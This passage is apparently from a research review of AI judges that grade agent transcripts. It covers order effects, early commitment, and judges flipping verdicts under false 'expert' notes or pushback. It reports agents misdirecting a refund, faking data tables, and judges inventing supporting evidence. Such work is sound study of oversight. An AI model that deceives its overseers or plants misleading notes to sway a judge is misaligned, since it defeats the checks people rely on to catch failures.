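The rule needs a reference, which most transcripts don't come with, and a developer who has a reliable one seldom needs a judge. Chlon and colleagues say that the rule doesn't apply without some form of verification, and that a language-model judge can supply the reference only after someone has checked the judge's calibration.

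The rule abstained on 24.1% of 528 test questions, and at most 0.7% of the answers it gave counted as hallucinations. Only 80.5% of its attempts completed the task correctly, which was measured separately. The test used the correct answers as the reference, so these results don't predict how well the rule would work for a judge without an answer key.

A simpler rule, which needs no reference, is to abstain when the verdict changes with the order of the evidence. Bounite and Iklassov required verdicts from three orders to agree, which cut contradictory decisions on the same packet from 3–47% to 0–2%, depending on the judge. But the judges abstained on 5% to 65% of packets, so people still have to do much of the work when a judge is order-sensitive.

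### A stable judge can still be wrong

Averaging removes disagreement between orders, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes in every order. Suppose the forgetful judge misreads the strongest piece of evidence as +2 instead of +3. Its average log-odds become −0.37, and it now rejects the run in 18 of 24 orders.

Paruchuri and colleagues' results suggest that this limitation matters in practice. In their tests with two Gemini models, a single call was right 62.9% of the time. A majority vote over three orders raised this to 64.8%, and a vote over six gave 64.0%. Choosing the best order with hindsight would have reached only 67.4%, so most of the errors had causes other than order.

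Chlon and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble can be "stably wrong," but their formulas don't support their claim that the abstention rule can catch such cases. Suppose a judge gives the correct verdict a probability of only 10% in every order, and the reference gives it 100%. The budget is −ln 0.1, or 2.30, which exceeds the requirement of 1.99, so the rule lets the judge answer. The budget measures the distance between the judge and the reference, so it grows as the judge becomes more wrong.

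Averaging is still worth using where order is a real source of error, since it removes one cause of arbitrary verdicts.

### Chronological records

The other objection is that averaging over different orders doesn't work for a chronological record. Chlon and colleagues accept this and exclude any evidence whose order carries meaning, which rules out shuffling a whole transcript.

A developer can still shuffle the parts that are interchangeable and leave everything else in place. They might also be able to number every step, shuffle the text and let the judge recover the order from the numbers. That would preserve the information but make the record harder to follow, so any change in the verdict might come from the extra difficulty.

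Partial shuffling does little for many of the cases that matter most. In the refund conversation, the checks on identity, delivery and the age of the order can be arranged in six sequences, but the request for card B, the refund to card A and the cheerful closing message must stay in their original sequence. If the judge gives too much weight to the closing message because it comes last, it will do so in all six versions.

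## Settling too early on one explanation

Weak hypothesis revision can happen in two ways. The judge may stop before it reads the decisive evidence, or it may read that evidence and keep its first explanation anyway.

Suppose a judge of the refund run has tools and opens the transcript a piece at a time. It reads the first hundred steps and the cheerful closing message, then passes the run without opening step 130, so it needs to read more. Another judge opens step 130, notes the refund to card A and still passes the run. More reading wouldn't help this second judge, because its mistake was not comparing the refund with the customer's request.

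Researchers use "premature commitment" loosely for both leaving a passage unread and keeping an explanation despite contrary evidence, so it is worth checking which one an experiment measured. The first can happen only when a judge chooses what to read. Its nearest equivalent in flattened single-pass judging is poor use of a badly placed passage. The second can affect any judge.

### Stopping with evidence unread

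The clearest test of early stopping comes from medical diagnosis. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, split 1,050 published case reports into single observations, about 26 per case, and revealed them to a model one at a time. After each one, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses, and choosing ended the case. Three other models had marked the earliest point at which the evidence ruled out every diagnosis but the right one. The researchers kept only cases where all three agreed.

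Qwen3-8B answered before that point in 99.1% of cases, and six stronger models did so in 25% to 79%. With thinking mode on, all seven answered early in at least 94% of cases, and the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B fell from 72.9% to 36.8%. Reasoning reduced order sensitivity in some of the earlier experiments, but it evidently doesn't keep models from answering before they have the evidence.

The researchers then blocked every answer before the marked point. In cases where a model had originally answered early, its accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, so these models could often use the missing evidence once they had it. A developer can't copy this method directly because it requires knowing in advance when the evidence is sufficient. The researchers also built a practical version, which requires the model to cite evidence for a proposed diagnosis and checks the citation before accepting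 the diagnosis. Accuracy rose by 12.0 to 51.1 percentage points across five models, but the system also gave them reference notes on telling the diagnoses apart, so waiting for enough evidence may explain only part of the gain.

Early stopping can also look like order sensitivity, because a different order changes what the model has seen when it decides to answer. Shuffling the observations before the marked point changed 29% to 53% of outcomes. Early stopping doesn't fully explain these changes, because outcomes still often differed when both versions of a case reached the marked point and the model gave the ten diagnoses nearly the same probabilities.

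### Reading the evidence and keeping the explanation

In other tasks, models have the decisive evidence and still give the wrong answer. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated 20-gene networks, each with one hidden fault. The agents ran experiments, named the fault and then proposed a repair. Because the researchers could simulate every possible fault, they knew which results would distinguish the true cause from a rival that initially looked just as likely.

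Where such a rival existed, agents got at least one of these results in 91% of sessions, then typically ran 16 more experiments. They named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. One agent got three results that contradicted its favoured explanation, but settled on that explanation 14 experiments later. Longer investigations didn't help either, since sessions with more experiments than the model's median succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest.

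To find out where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues cut off the records of 43 sessions just before the diagnosis and gave them to seven models. The models' task was similar to that of a judge reading a log.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible causes and the result each predicts | Near 100% for six of seven models |
| The full record, two possible causes and their predictions | 88–100% |
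| The full record and two possible causes, without predictions | 51–74% |
| The full record alone | 37–77% |

The models could find the decisive result in the record, and in a separate test they nearly always gave up a contradicted hypothesis when given the predictions. But they had trouble working out the predictions themselves, which may often explain their apparent stubbornness. The records were only 1,000 to 1,500 tokens long, so longer transcripts could cause problems that this test didn't detect.

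In the refund case, the explanation "the agent did its job" predicts that the refund call will contain card B. A judge that never works this out has nothing to compare with card A. A developer could add a rubric item that checks whether the refund went to the card the customer named, but this only works for mistakes the developer has thought of.

Pushing a model to revise its hypothesis risks making it change its mind too readily. When two causes predicted almost the same result, the models should have said that the result didn't settle which was right, but they did so only 30% to 53% of the time. They also abandoned their current hypothesis without good reason in 5 to 13 of 43 such cases.

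*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) found a similar gap in actual judges, though on short fact-checking tasks. The judges could mark a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. On 150 claims whose correct label was "conflicting", four judges picked one side in 21% to 48% of cases. Xu then asked the judges in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two of them answered reliably enough to use, and they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side. They reported a conflict in fewer than 12% of the cases where they had correctly picked a side, so they weren't simply agreeing with the question. Nobody has independently validated the dataset's "conflicting" labels, but the result is hard to explain as a failure to notice the conflicting evidence.

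Judges can make this mistake even when they have tools. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated but still marked the run as a failure because of a false note in which a supposed expert reported a problem.

The broadest figures are also harder to interpret. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs by scientific agents. They report that agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the reasoning steps, so the figures depend on a language model reading transcripts. An agent whose first hypothesis was right may also have had nothing to revise, so the 26% isn't a success rate.

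### Two measures of commitment

Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, propose a remedy for judges that settle too early on one explanation. They cite two papers about other models as part of their evidence that judges do this, but neither paper shows a judge stopping too soon or rejecting contrary evidence.

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions with a search tool, ten times each, and measured how similar its hidden states (the vectors inside the model) were across runs at the fourth step. Where the states were more alike, the lengths of the runs varied less, with a correlation of −0.35. This shows that the agent's behaviour had stabilised by the fourth step, but possibly for the good reason that the runs had retrieved similar texts. The similarity of those texts predicted the variation in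 length better (−0.63), and controlling for it almost eliminated the original correlation.

Average similarity also doesn't distinguish questions the agent usually got right (0.903) from those it consistently got wrong (0.932), because the difference is within the noise. Mehta and Datta say they never observed a run revising its conclusion or rejecting a correction, so their paper measures neither of the two faults, despite its title.

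Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, comes closer to the second fault. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. In the simplest example, the error is that 1 + 1 = 3. The "blind spot" is

B = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the average was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could usually correct the error but didn't do so without the added word.

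This fault could matter for a judge that writes its rationale before its verdict. If it wrongly writes early on that the agent refunded the requested card, it may not correct the statement later. But Tsui showed the models no new evidence, so the test measures whether a model corrects its own statement, not whether it revises a view in light of new evidence. The blind spot was also small or even negative in reasoning models. Raj and colleagues' two main judges used reasoning at high settings, so Tsui's headline figure is weak evidence about them.

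### Continual Search

Raj and colleagues at Scale AI work on root-cause attribution, which means finding the step and component responsible for a failed run. Their main judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had tools for opening and searching a run's files.

The judge first answers the benchmark's usual prompt. The researchers then continue that session in two separate branches for three more turns each, so both start with the same answer and the same evidence already read. In the control branch, Passive Continuation, every turn repeats the instruction "Reconsider and reverify your current answer." In the other, Continual Search, the researchers ask the judge to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hasn't examined.

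The search prompts depend on the benchmark. When a run has separate files, the second turn tells the judge that its answer is untested and asks it to reread the transcript from the start, reach a new answer independently and keep the better-supported of the two. The third and fourth turns list the files the judge hasn't opened and tell it to open them all. In these turns, it may change its answer only to an earlier cause, and only if it supplies an exact supporting quotation. In TRAIL, the judge must instead list all errors in a single file, so it rereads the parts it covered least and adds any errors it finds.

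Existing benchmarks had fairly short records, so the researchers also built MegaRCA-Mix, a set of 50 failed runs in which people labelled the first consequential error. Each run includes the transcript, configuration files, system logs and the output of the program that graded the agent.

The table gives the score for the first answer, then the scores after four turns of the control and of Continual Search.

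| Benchmark | Runs | Median length (tokens) | GPT-5.5: first / control / search | Opus 4.8: first / control / search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 50 | 286,000 | 0.356 / 0.569 / 0.569 | 0.471 / 0.479 / 0.608 |
| TRAIL | 148 | 100,000 | 0.429 / 0.459 / 0.494 | 0.482 / 0.488 / 0.543 |
| TELBench | 33 | 39,000 | 0.182 / 0.212 / 0.242 | 0.091 / 0.091 / 0.152 |
| AgentRx | 29 | 7,200 | 0.310 / 0.345 / 0.241 | 0.414 / 0.379 / 0.379 |
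| Who&When | 126 | 2,400 | 0.516 / 0.492 / 0.437 | 0.373 / 0.349 / 0.349 |

The scores are not comparable between rows. MegaRCA-Mix and TRAIL score the error categories the judge names, using F1, which balances missed labels against false ones. The other three benchmarks count the runs in which the judge picks exactly the right place. TRAIL also has a stricter measure, the share of labelled errors for which the judge gets both the place and the category right. On this measure, Continual Search scored 0.207 with GPT-5.5, against 0.170 for the control, and 0.152 with Opus 4.8, against 0.135, so both judges still failed to identify most of the errors correctly.

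### Does unread evidence explain the gains?

Raj and colleagues argue that a judge's first attempt leaves important evidence unread, and that Continual Search improves the answer by making the judge read more of it. If so, the method should help most when the first attempt leaves a lot unread.

The claim about unread evidence is well supported. On MegaRCA-Mix, Opus 4.8 had examined 70.5% of the key files when it gave its first answer. Even by the second turn, it had opened the main transcript in only 38 of the 50 runs. The prompt included an instruction to look into the files "rigorously, without being lazy". It also included judge votes from an earlier round, which may have led the model to read less. Because of those votes, the first score on this benchmark doesn't measure how well a judge does starting from scratch.

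Continual Search also made Opus 4.8 read more. On MegaRCA-Mix, its coverage of the key files rose to 98.5%, compared with 75.6% in the control. This difference is expected, since the search prompts list the unopened files and the control prompt doesn't. On TRAIL, the amount of text it had read, not counting repeats, grew from about 20,000 tokens to 24,000, compared with 21,000 in the control.

We can be less sure that the extra reading caused the better scores. In one run, the judge first blamed the agent for giving up after a short wait. It then opened a configuration file and a console log and found that the agent had waited the full 180 seconds while the environment sent nothing. It correctly changed its answer to a fault in the environment. This is what we would expect if the argument is right, but it also shows the judge revising its explanation once it had the facts.

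But the two branches differ in more than how much the judge reads. Unlike the control, Continual Search also asks for an independent second answer and has a rule about earlier causes that suits benchmarks asking for the first error. A side experiment on MegaRCA-Mix suggests that these differences matter. Opus 4.8's F1 for recognising failures caused by defects in the benchmark itself rose from 0.10 to 0.67 on the second turn and then stayed there. The judge receives the list of unopened files only on the third turn, so opening the remaining files did not improve this score. To isolate the effect of reading, the researchers could have given the control the same request and rule, but no instruction to open new files.

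GPT-5.5's results on MegaRCA-Mix are an even clearer problem for the argument. The bare request to reconsider raised its score from 0.356 to 0.569, and Continual Search did no better. Perhaps GPT-5.5 went back and read more without being told to, but the reading figures cover only Opus 4.8, so we can't check this.

The results by length are mixed. On the short AgentRx and Who&When logs, the judges had usually read nearly everything the first time, and Continual Search lowered scores on both benchmarks. GPT-5.5 went from 65 correct answers to 55 on the 126 Who&When runs. Raj and colleagues attribute such losses to the pressure of repeated questioning, which can lead a judge to abandon a correct verdict. The drop fits that explanation, but these two benchmarks also used different search prompts from the others, which had the judge weigh a set of candidate errors.

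Opus 4.8 gained nothing from Continual Search on the largest third of logs in either MegaRCA-Mix or TELBench. If unread evidence were the main obstacle, these logs should show the largest gains. Those thirds contain only about 17 and 11 runs, so the result could be chance. It could also mean that very large logs are hard to diagnose even for a judge that has opened every file.

Small samples weaken the favourable results too. On TELBench, Continual Search beat the control by one run with GPT-5.5 and two with Opus 4.8. On MegaRCA-Mix, Opus 4.8's gain of 0.129 over the control equals six or seven of the 50 runs going from completely wrong to completely right, and the researchers report no repeat of that experiment. The evidence from TRAIL is stronger, because they tested Opus 4.8 on it four times and Continual Search beat the control each time, by 0.021 to 0.064. Continual Search averaged 0.524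 across the four tests, a little below the 0.543 in the table, and the control averaged 0.477.

The conclusion that "effective search supersedes raw model scale" is too strong. On TRAIL, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.505 and the more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 0.498, but both used Continual Search, so the comparison shows that the choice between these two models made little difference on this benchmark. Showing that search can replace a stronger model would require the weaker model with search to match the stronger one without it.

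None of this measures flattened single-pass judging, because even the first answer comes from a judge with tools. A judge with all the files in its prompt couldn't leave one unopened, and most MegaRCA-Mix records would fit in a million-token window. Raj and colleagues didn't include such a judge, which might do better or worse than the tool-using one.

Their results show that tools alone don't prevent early commitment. Opus 4.8 could have opened every file before its first answer but didn't. Tools also don't help every model. On the harder part of the benchmark from Lù and colleagues, tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successful and failed runs) from 68.6% to 80.9%, but Qwen 3.6 27B scored 77.6% without tools and 70.4% with them.

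### Repeated sampling and panels

A developer could instead spend the extra calls on independent verdicts. In self-consistency, the same model judges the run several times and the developer takes the majority answer. A judge panel takes the majority answer from different models. Raj and colleagues tried both on TRAIL, with four samples per judge for self-consistency and a panel of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6.

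| Method on TRAIL | Opus 4.8: weighted F1 | Opus 4.8: cost per run | GPT-5.5: weighted F1 | GPT-5.5: cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 0.482 | $1.59 | 0.429 | $2.22 |
| Self-consistency | 0.430 | $6.52 | 0.383 | $8.65 |
| Judge panel | 0.431 | $4.73 | 0.431 | $4.73 |
| Continual Search | 0.543 | $3.43 | 0.494 | $5.83 |

The panel is the same in both columns. Continual Search scored higher than a single answer and cost a little over twice as much. Its gains don't come just from spending more, because self-consistency cost about four times as much as a single answer and scored lower.

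TRAIL may be an unusually bad task for voting, because the judge has to find every error in a run and a majority vote would discard an error that only one of four samples found. Pooling all the findings and then checking them might have worked better. When a judge gives only one verdict, such as pass or fail, voting should at least do less harm.

Taking a majority vote among several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five judges catches a wrong refund in 70% of runs. If their misses are independent, the majority is right in about 84% of runs. If they all miss it in the same 30% of runs, the majority is right in 70%, the same as a single judge. If none of the judges opens the file that records the refund, they all miss it, and their agreement makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

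Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The number of effective votes in a panel of k judges is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If φ is 0, every vote counts in full, and if φ is 1, the whole panel is worth one vote. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

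All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a developer would need labelled examples to identify that judge. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

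The judges could see all of each item, which was only a sentence or two long, so their shared errors must have come from similar interpretations, not from overlooking the same passage. People also disagreed about the right answer on some of these items. Raj and colleagues didn't measure how much their panel's errors overlapped on TRAIL. If the correlation was about the same as Kohli found, their four judges were worth about 1.8 independent votes. The correlation could be higher for long records if the judges tend to open the same files first and stop at the same plausible explanation.

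## Judges given a verdict or pressed to change one

A judge that settles too early on one explanation usually came up with it on its own, but judges often receive one in the prompt too. The prompt may include a score from an earlier round, a reviewer's comment, or a triage label from a cheaper model that screened the run first. In the root-cause experiments by Raj and colleagues, it sometimes included other judges' votes.

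A developer can delete a supplied verdict from the prompt, but can't delete a view that the judge forms while reading. The developer can, however, hide the judge's earlier answers from it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of doing so in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then gave it advice from a fictitious second model and asked again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when that answer was replaced with "xx". Some of the changes were chance, but showing Gemma its first answer clearly made it more likely to keep that answer. A developer who wants an independent second verdict should therefore ask for it in a new conversation.

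### Anchoring, confirmation bias and deference

Suppose the judge of the refund run receives a note from a reviewer who gave the agent 9 out of 10. The note could mislead the judge in several ways.

**Anchoring** is the pull of a number seen earlier on a later estimate, even if the number is irrelevant. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop and then estimated what share of African countries belonged to the UN. They said 25% if the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% if it had stopped at 65. To test a judge for anchoring, a tester can change a score shown to it from 9 to 3 and see whether the judge's own score also drops.

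**Confirmation bias** is a tendency to look for evidence that supports a view one already has, or to interpret evidence as supporting it. A judge with this bias might never open step 130, or might open it and decide that any of the customer's cards is acceptable. The tester has to compare what the judge reads and how it describes it, with and without the note.

**Deference** means accepting a verdict because of who gave it. A deferential judge might write that the money went to the wrong card and still pass the run because the reviewer passed it. Only the judge's verdict changes, not its findings. It should defer less if the note comes from someone with less authority.

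A judge's explanation may not reveal what influenced its verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added false labels to pairs of answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, but 42% when the labels were swapped. Neither of the two judges they tested ever mentioned a label in its reasons.

### A previous score in the prompt

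In an August 2026 paper, Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. One version of the prompt included no history, a second described the text as a revision, and a third added an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers picked at random from below the threshold. They made 192,000 calls in total. The table compares the third version with the first.

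| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. It was much smaller for code review (0.05 on average) than for summaries, creative writing and factual answers (0.28 to 0.34).

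It is less clear that this is anchoring. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's mean score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and to 4.36 when it included a previous score. But the drop was about the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9, so GPT-4.1 may have scored the text lower because it was told an earlier version had failed. On a summary, by contrast, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the previous score, as anchoring predicts. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of the previous score, because the prompt that included it also added an attempt number. The judges also had no way to tell that the previous score was random, and giving a genuine score a little weight would have been reasonable.

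The researchers tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on the same summary. Including a previous score lowered the judge's score by 0.43 with no remedy, by 0.63 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and by 0.46 when it warned the judge to disregard previous scores. The warning raised the judge's score from 3.82 to 4.04, just above the threshold, when the prompt included a previous score, and from 4.25 to 4.50 when it didn't. A developer who tested only prompts with a previous score would have mistaken this general increase for a sign that the warning worked. The warning did stop the size of the previous score from influencing the result, so it seems to have removed anchoring in the strict sense but not the general drop.

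The same warning did better on real data. A messaging company had 441 messages with human labels for compliance with its rules. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these without seeing the old label, but only 25 when the prompt included it. On the other 219 messages, a false label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the false label. A remedy that works on one task may therefore fail on another. It is safer to leave the earlier verdict out of the prompt when the judge doesn't need it.

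### A false note to a judge with tools

*Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026), by researchers mostly at Amazon, tested whether judges are harder to mislead when they have tools to check what they read. It used five datasets of agent runs, covering file tasks, database tasks, web research, terminal tasks and software repairs. Each of four judges assessed every run three times, and its majority verdict counted. The judge then assessed the run three more times with a note in its instructions, in which a supposed domain expert asserted the opposite verdict without giving evidence.

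The harmful flip rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. Averaged over the five datasets, it was 40% for Claude Opus 4.7, which matches the paper's headline figure of "up to 40%", 39% for Qwen3-235B, 27% for GPT-OSS-120B and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rates for individual pairs of judge and dataset ranged from 3% to 77%, though the highest comes from only 47 runs. Opus was the most accurate judge without the note, at 76.3%, but its accuracy fell to 47.0% when the note contradicted every correct verdict. Sonnet's fell from 74.7% to 66.8%. Sonnet may have had an advantage because it had produced the runs in two of the datasets.

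A panel of three models then compared each harmful flip with the same judge's work without the note, and sorted the flips into three mechanisms:

- **Over-trust.** The judge investigates properly, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it to match the note. The judge that confirmed the migration of all 200 database rows went on to write, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."
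- **Fabricated support.** The judge invents evidence or a requirement. One judge confirmed that nine files were in the right folders, then failed the run because the agent had supposedly worked in a backup directory. Its own check had shown that this was the directory it was meant to assess.
- **Under-investigation.** The judge stops at the first sign that the note is right. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up its own 12-row tables. Without the note, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the real tables and caught the mistake. With a note that called the work complete, it stopped after 11 calls and rated the work 95% complete.

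Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful flips by Sonnet and 75% of those by Opus. The two open-weight judges' flips were spread more evenly over the three mechanisms. Three people who independently labelled 97 flips also attributed most of them (73%) to over-trust. They found fabrication in only 9, whereas the panel found it in 26, so the paper's figures for fabrication are probably too high.

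The paper's over-trust category is mostly deference, but it also includes judges that read the same evidence more harshly because of the note. In one case, an agent's answer cited a web page in a footnote without linking to it. The judge accepted this when it wasn't given the note but counted it as a failure when it was, which is confirmation bias. The figures of 67% and 75% include both deference and confirmation bias.

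The Claude judges flipped more often in the runs where they took more turns (correlations of +0.21 for Opus and +0.23 for Sonnet), while the two open-weight judges flipped less often. The paper concludes that telling a judge to look harder won't solve the problem. That goes beyond the evidence, because the judges chose how long to investigate. Difficult cases may take more turns and also be easier to flip, and a judge that finds evidence against the note may keep looking because of it. To test the paper's conclusion, researchers would have to set the amount of investigation themselves.

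The wording of the note mattered a great deal. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which types of error a failed run contained. In one comparison, a note asserting that the run contained errors led Sonnet to mark 65% of the types it had previously left unmarked. A note that only asked it to check for them had about a third of that effect. Notes from a "domain expert" had twice the effect of notes from another language model, and notes that said "definitely" had almost three times the effect of notes that said "possibly". A developer who has to pass on a triage label could therefore phrase it as something to check.

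A note in the judge's instructions closed 77% of the gap on this measure. The same note closed 66% as a user message after the transcript, 43% as an agent message in the same place, and 34% when five copies were scattered through the transcript. The judge evidently gave less weight to text that seemed to be part of the transcript it was inspecting. This is only weak evidence of a position effect, because most of the difference came from changing the note's apparent author rather than its position.

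### What a guard instruction costs

The note also flipped some wrong verdicts to correct ones, and a remedy that makes the judge ignore the note will lose some of these helpful flips. The researchers tested four remedies on Sonnet.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts the note made wrong | Wrong verdicts the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line guard: earlier reviews may be unreliable, so reach your own conclusion | 5% | 12% |
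| Set of rules drawn from the judge's past failures | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that overturns a "fail" without a specific observed failure | 16% | 29% |

The paper emphasises that the guard removed more helpful flips (18 points) than harmful ones (13 points). But whether that is a bad trade depends on how often the notes are right. Let q be the share of notes contradicting the judge that are correct. For every 100 such notes, a judge without the guard gains 30q correct verdicts and loses 18(1 − q), while a judge with the guard gains 12q and loses 5(1 − q). The guard is better if

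12q − 5(1 − q) > 30q − 18(1 − q), or q < 13/31 ≈ 0.42.

In the experiment, the note always contradicted a judge that was right about three quarters of the time, so q was about 0.25 and the guard was worth having. If a careful human reviewer wrote the notes, the reviewer might well be right in more than 42% of the disagreements, and the guard would then make the verdicts worse.

This supports the researchers' conclusion that developers should calibrate judges, not just blind them to context. About a third of the helpful flips came from better investigation. For example, one judge couldn't open a web page and assumed the agent had described it correctly. With the note, it found an archived copy and saw the agent was wrong. A calibrated judge would keep corrections like this one and ignore a bare assertion. None of the four remedies does that, but a developer could try to approximate it by taking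 a verdict first, then showing the note, and accepting a change only if the judge cites something it had missed.

The note was also unusually blunt, claiming certainty without giving reasons. A real reviewer would probably mention a particular step, which could make a false note more persuasive or easier to refute. A much weaker note, from someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the run, still flipped 11% of correct verdicts on average. Some of those flips may be due to chance, since two majority verdicts, each based on three runs, can differ even without a note. The guard's results are probably optimistic because the researchers knew what kind of note it had to resist.

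### Dropping a correct verdict under pressure

A judge can also give up a correct verdict too easily, which may be why Continual Search lowered scores on short logs. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), an early study of the problem, gave models a classification task and then challenged their answers. The challenges ranged from the question in the title to an objection from a user with a Ph.D. in linguistics. Accuracy fell by 5% to 25%. The study included only models that beat guessing by at least five points on the task, and such models would lose accuracy even if they changed answers at random.

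Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, directly compared how models respond under pressure with how they judge. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers collected opposing answers from other models. They presented each opposing answer either as a user's reply or next to the model's own answer in a new prompt, where they asked the model which was better.

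| How the model received the opposing answer | Switched when its first answer was right | Switched when its first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 31% | 56% |
| As a user's reply, with reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| As a user's reply, "The answer should be C", no reasoning | 76% | 93% |

The same argument was more persuasive as a reply for seven of the eight models, and a confident reply with no argument was the most persuasive. The models still always switched more often when their first answer was wrong than when it was right. Kim and Khashabi use the difference between these two switch rates as a measure of benefit, but their test had about as many wrong first answers as right ones. If a judge is right 80% of the time and someone challenges every verdict with a bare assertion, these rates imply that, out of every 100 verdicts, it will correct about 19 wrong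 ones and abandon about 61 right ones.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on pairs of chat answers. The judges changed 2 of 200 verdicts when the researchers repeated the prompt, and none when asked neutrally to reconsider. They changed 49% of their verdicts when the researchers argued for the other answer, and 74% when that argument cited experts.

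In a second test, the challenge supported one of the two answers regardless of which the judge had chosen, and 19.4% of verdicts changed. Overall, the judges were no more likely than before to pick the answer that the challenge supported, so about half of the changes must have been from that answer to the other one. The changes look more like a reaction to any challenge than like persuasion.

Newer judges also change their verdicts under pressure. Researchers at Meta tested nine of them in *Jagged Judges* (2026), mostly on deciding whether a text was harmful or written by AI. Rewording or repeating the prompt changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Scripted objections changed 25% to 71%, and another model that adapted its arguments over ten turns changed 62% to 91%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable judge when the prompt was repeated but only the sixth most stable under sustained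 pressure, so a repeat test can't show how easily a judge will change its verdict when challenged. The researchers had chosen difficult cases. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted objections was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the share changed by the adaptive model was about the same.

Repeating a mild objection had little further effect after the second turn, which suggests that the type of pressure matters more than the number of turns. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) has a useful design for separating the two. The user pushes the same answer in the same words in every condition, and only the sentence before the push varies. One condition omits that sentence, so it measures the effect of repetition alone.

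### When a judge should change its mind

Most judges in use today give one verdict and never receive an objection. When a judge does receive one, through an appeal or a prompt to reconsider, a high flip rate is bad only if the verdicts shouldn't have changed.

Even the share of harmful changes can be misleading. Dutta and Moharir report that 64% of the reversals they could check were harmful. But their judges had initially been right 68% of the time, so reversing verdicts at random would have made 68% of reversals harmful. The judges reversed 45% of their correct verdicts and 54% of their wrong ones, which is slightly better than random. In *Jagged Judges*, 56% to 63% of the changes after scripted objections were harmful. The objections therefore lowered accuracy overall, but these figures don't establish whether the judges could tell a good objection from a bad one.

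Kumaran and colleagues use a better standard, which is how far Bayes' rule would move the judge. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that a run failed, and a reviewer who is right 70% of the time thinks it passed. If their errors are independent, the probability that the run failed is now

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

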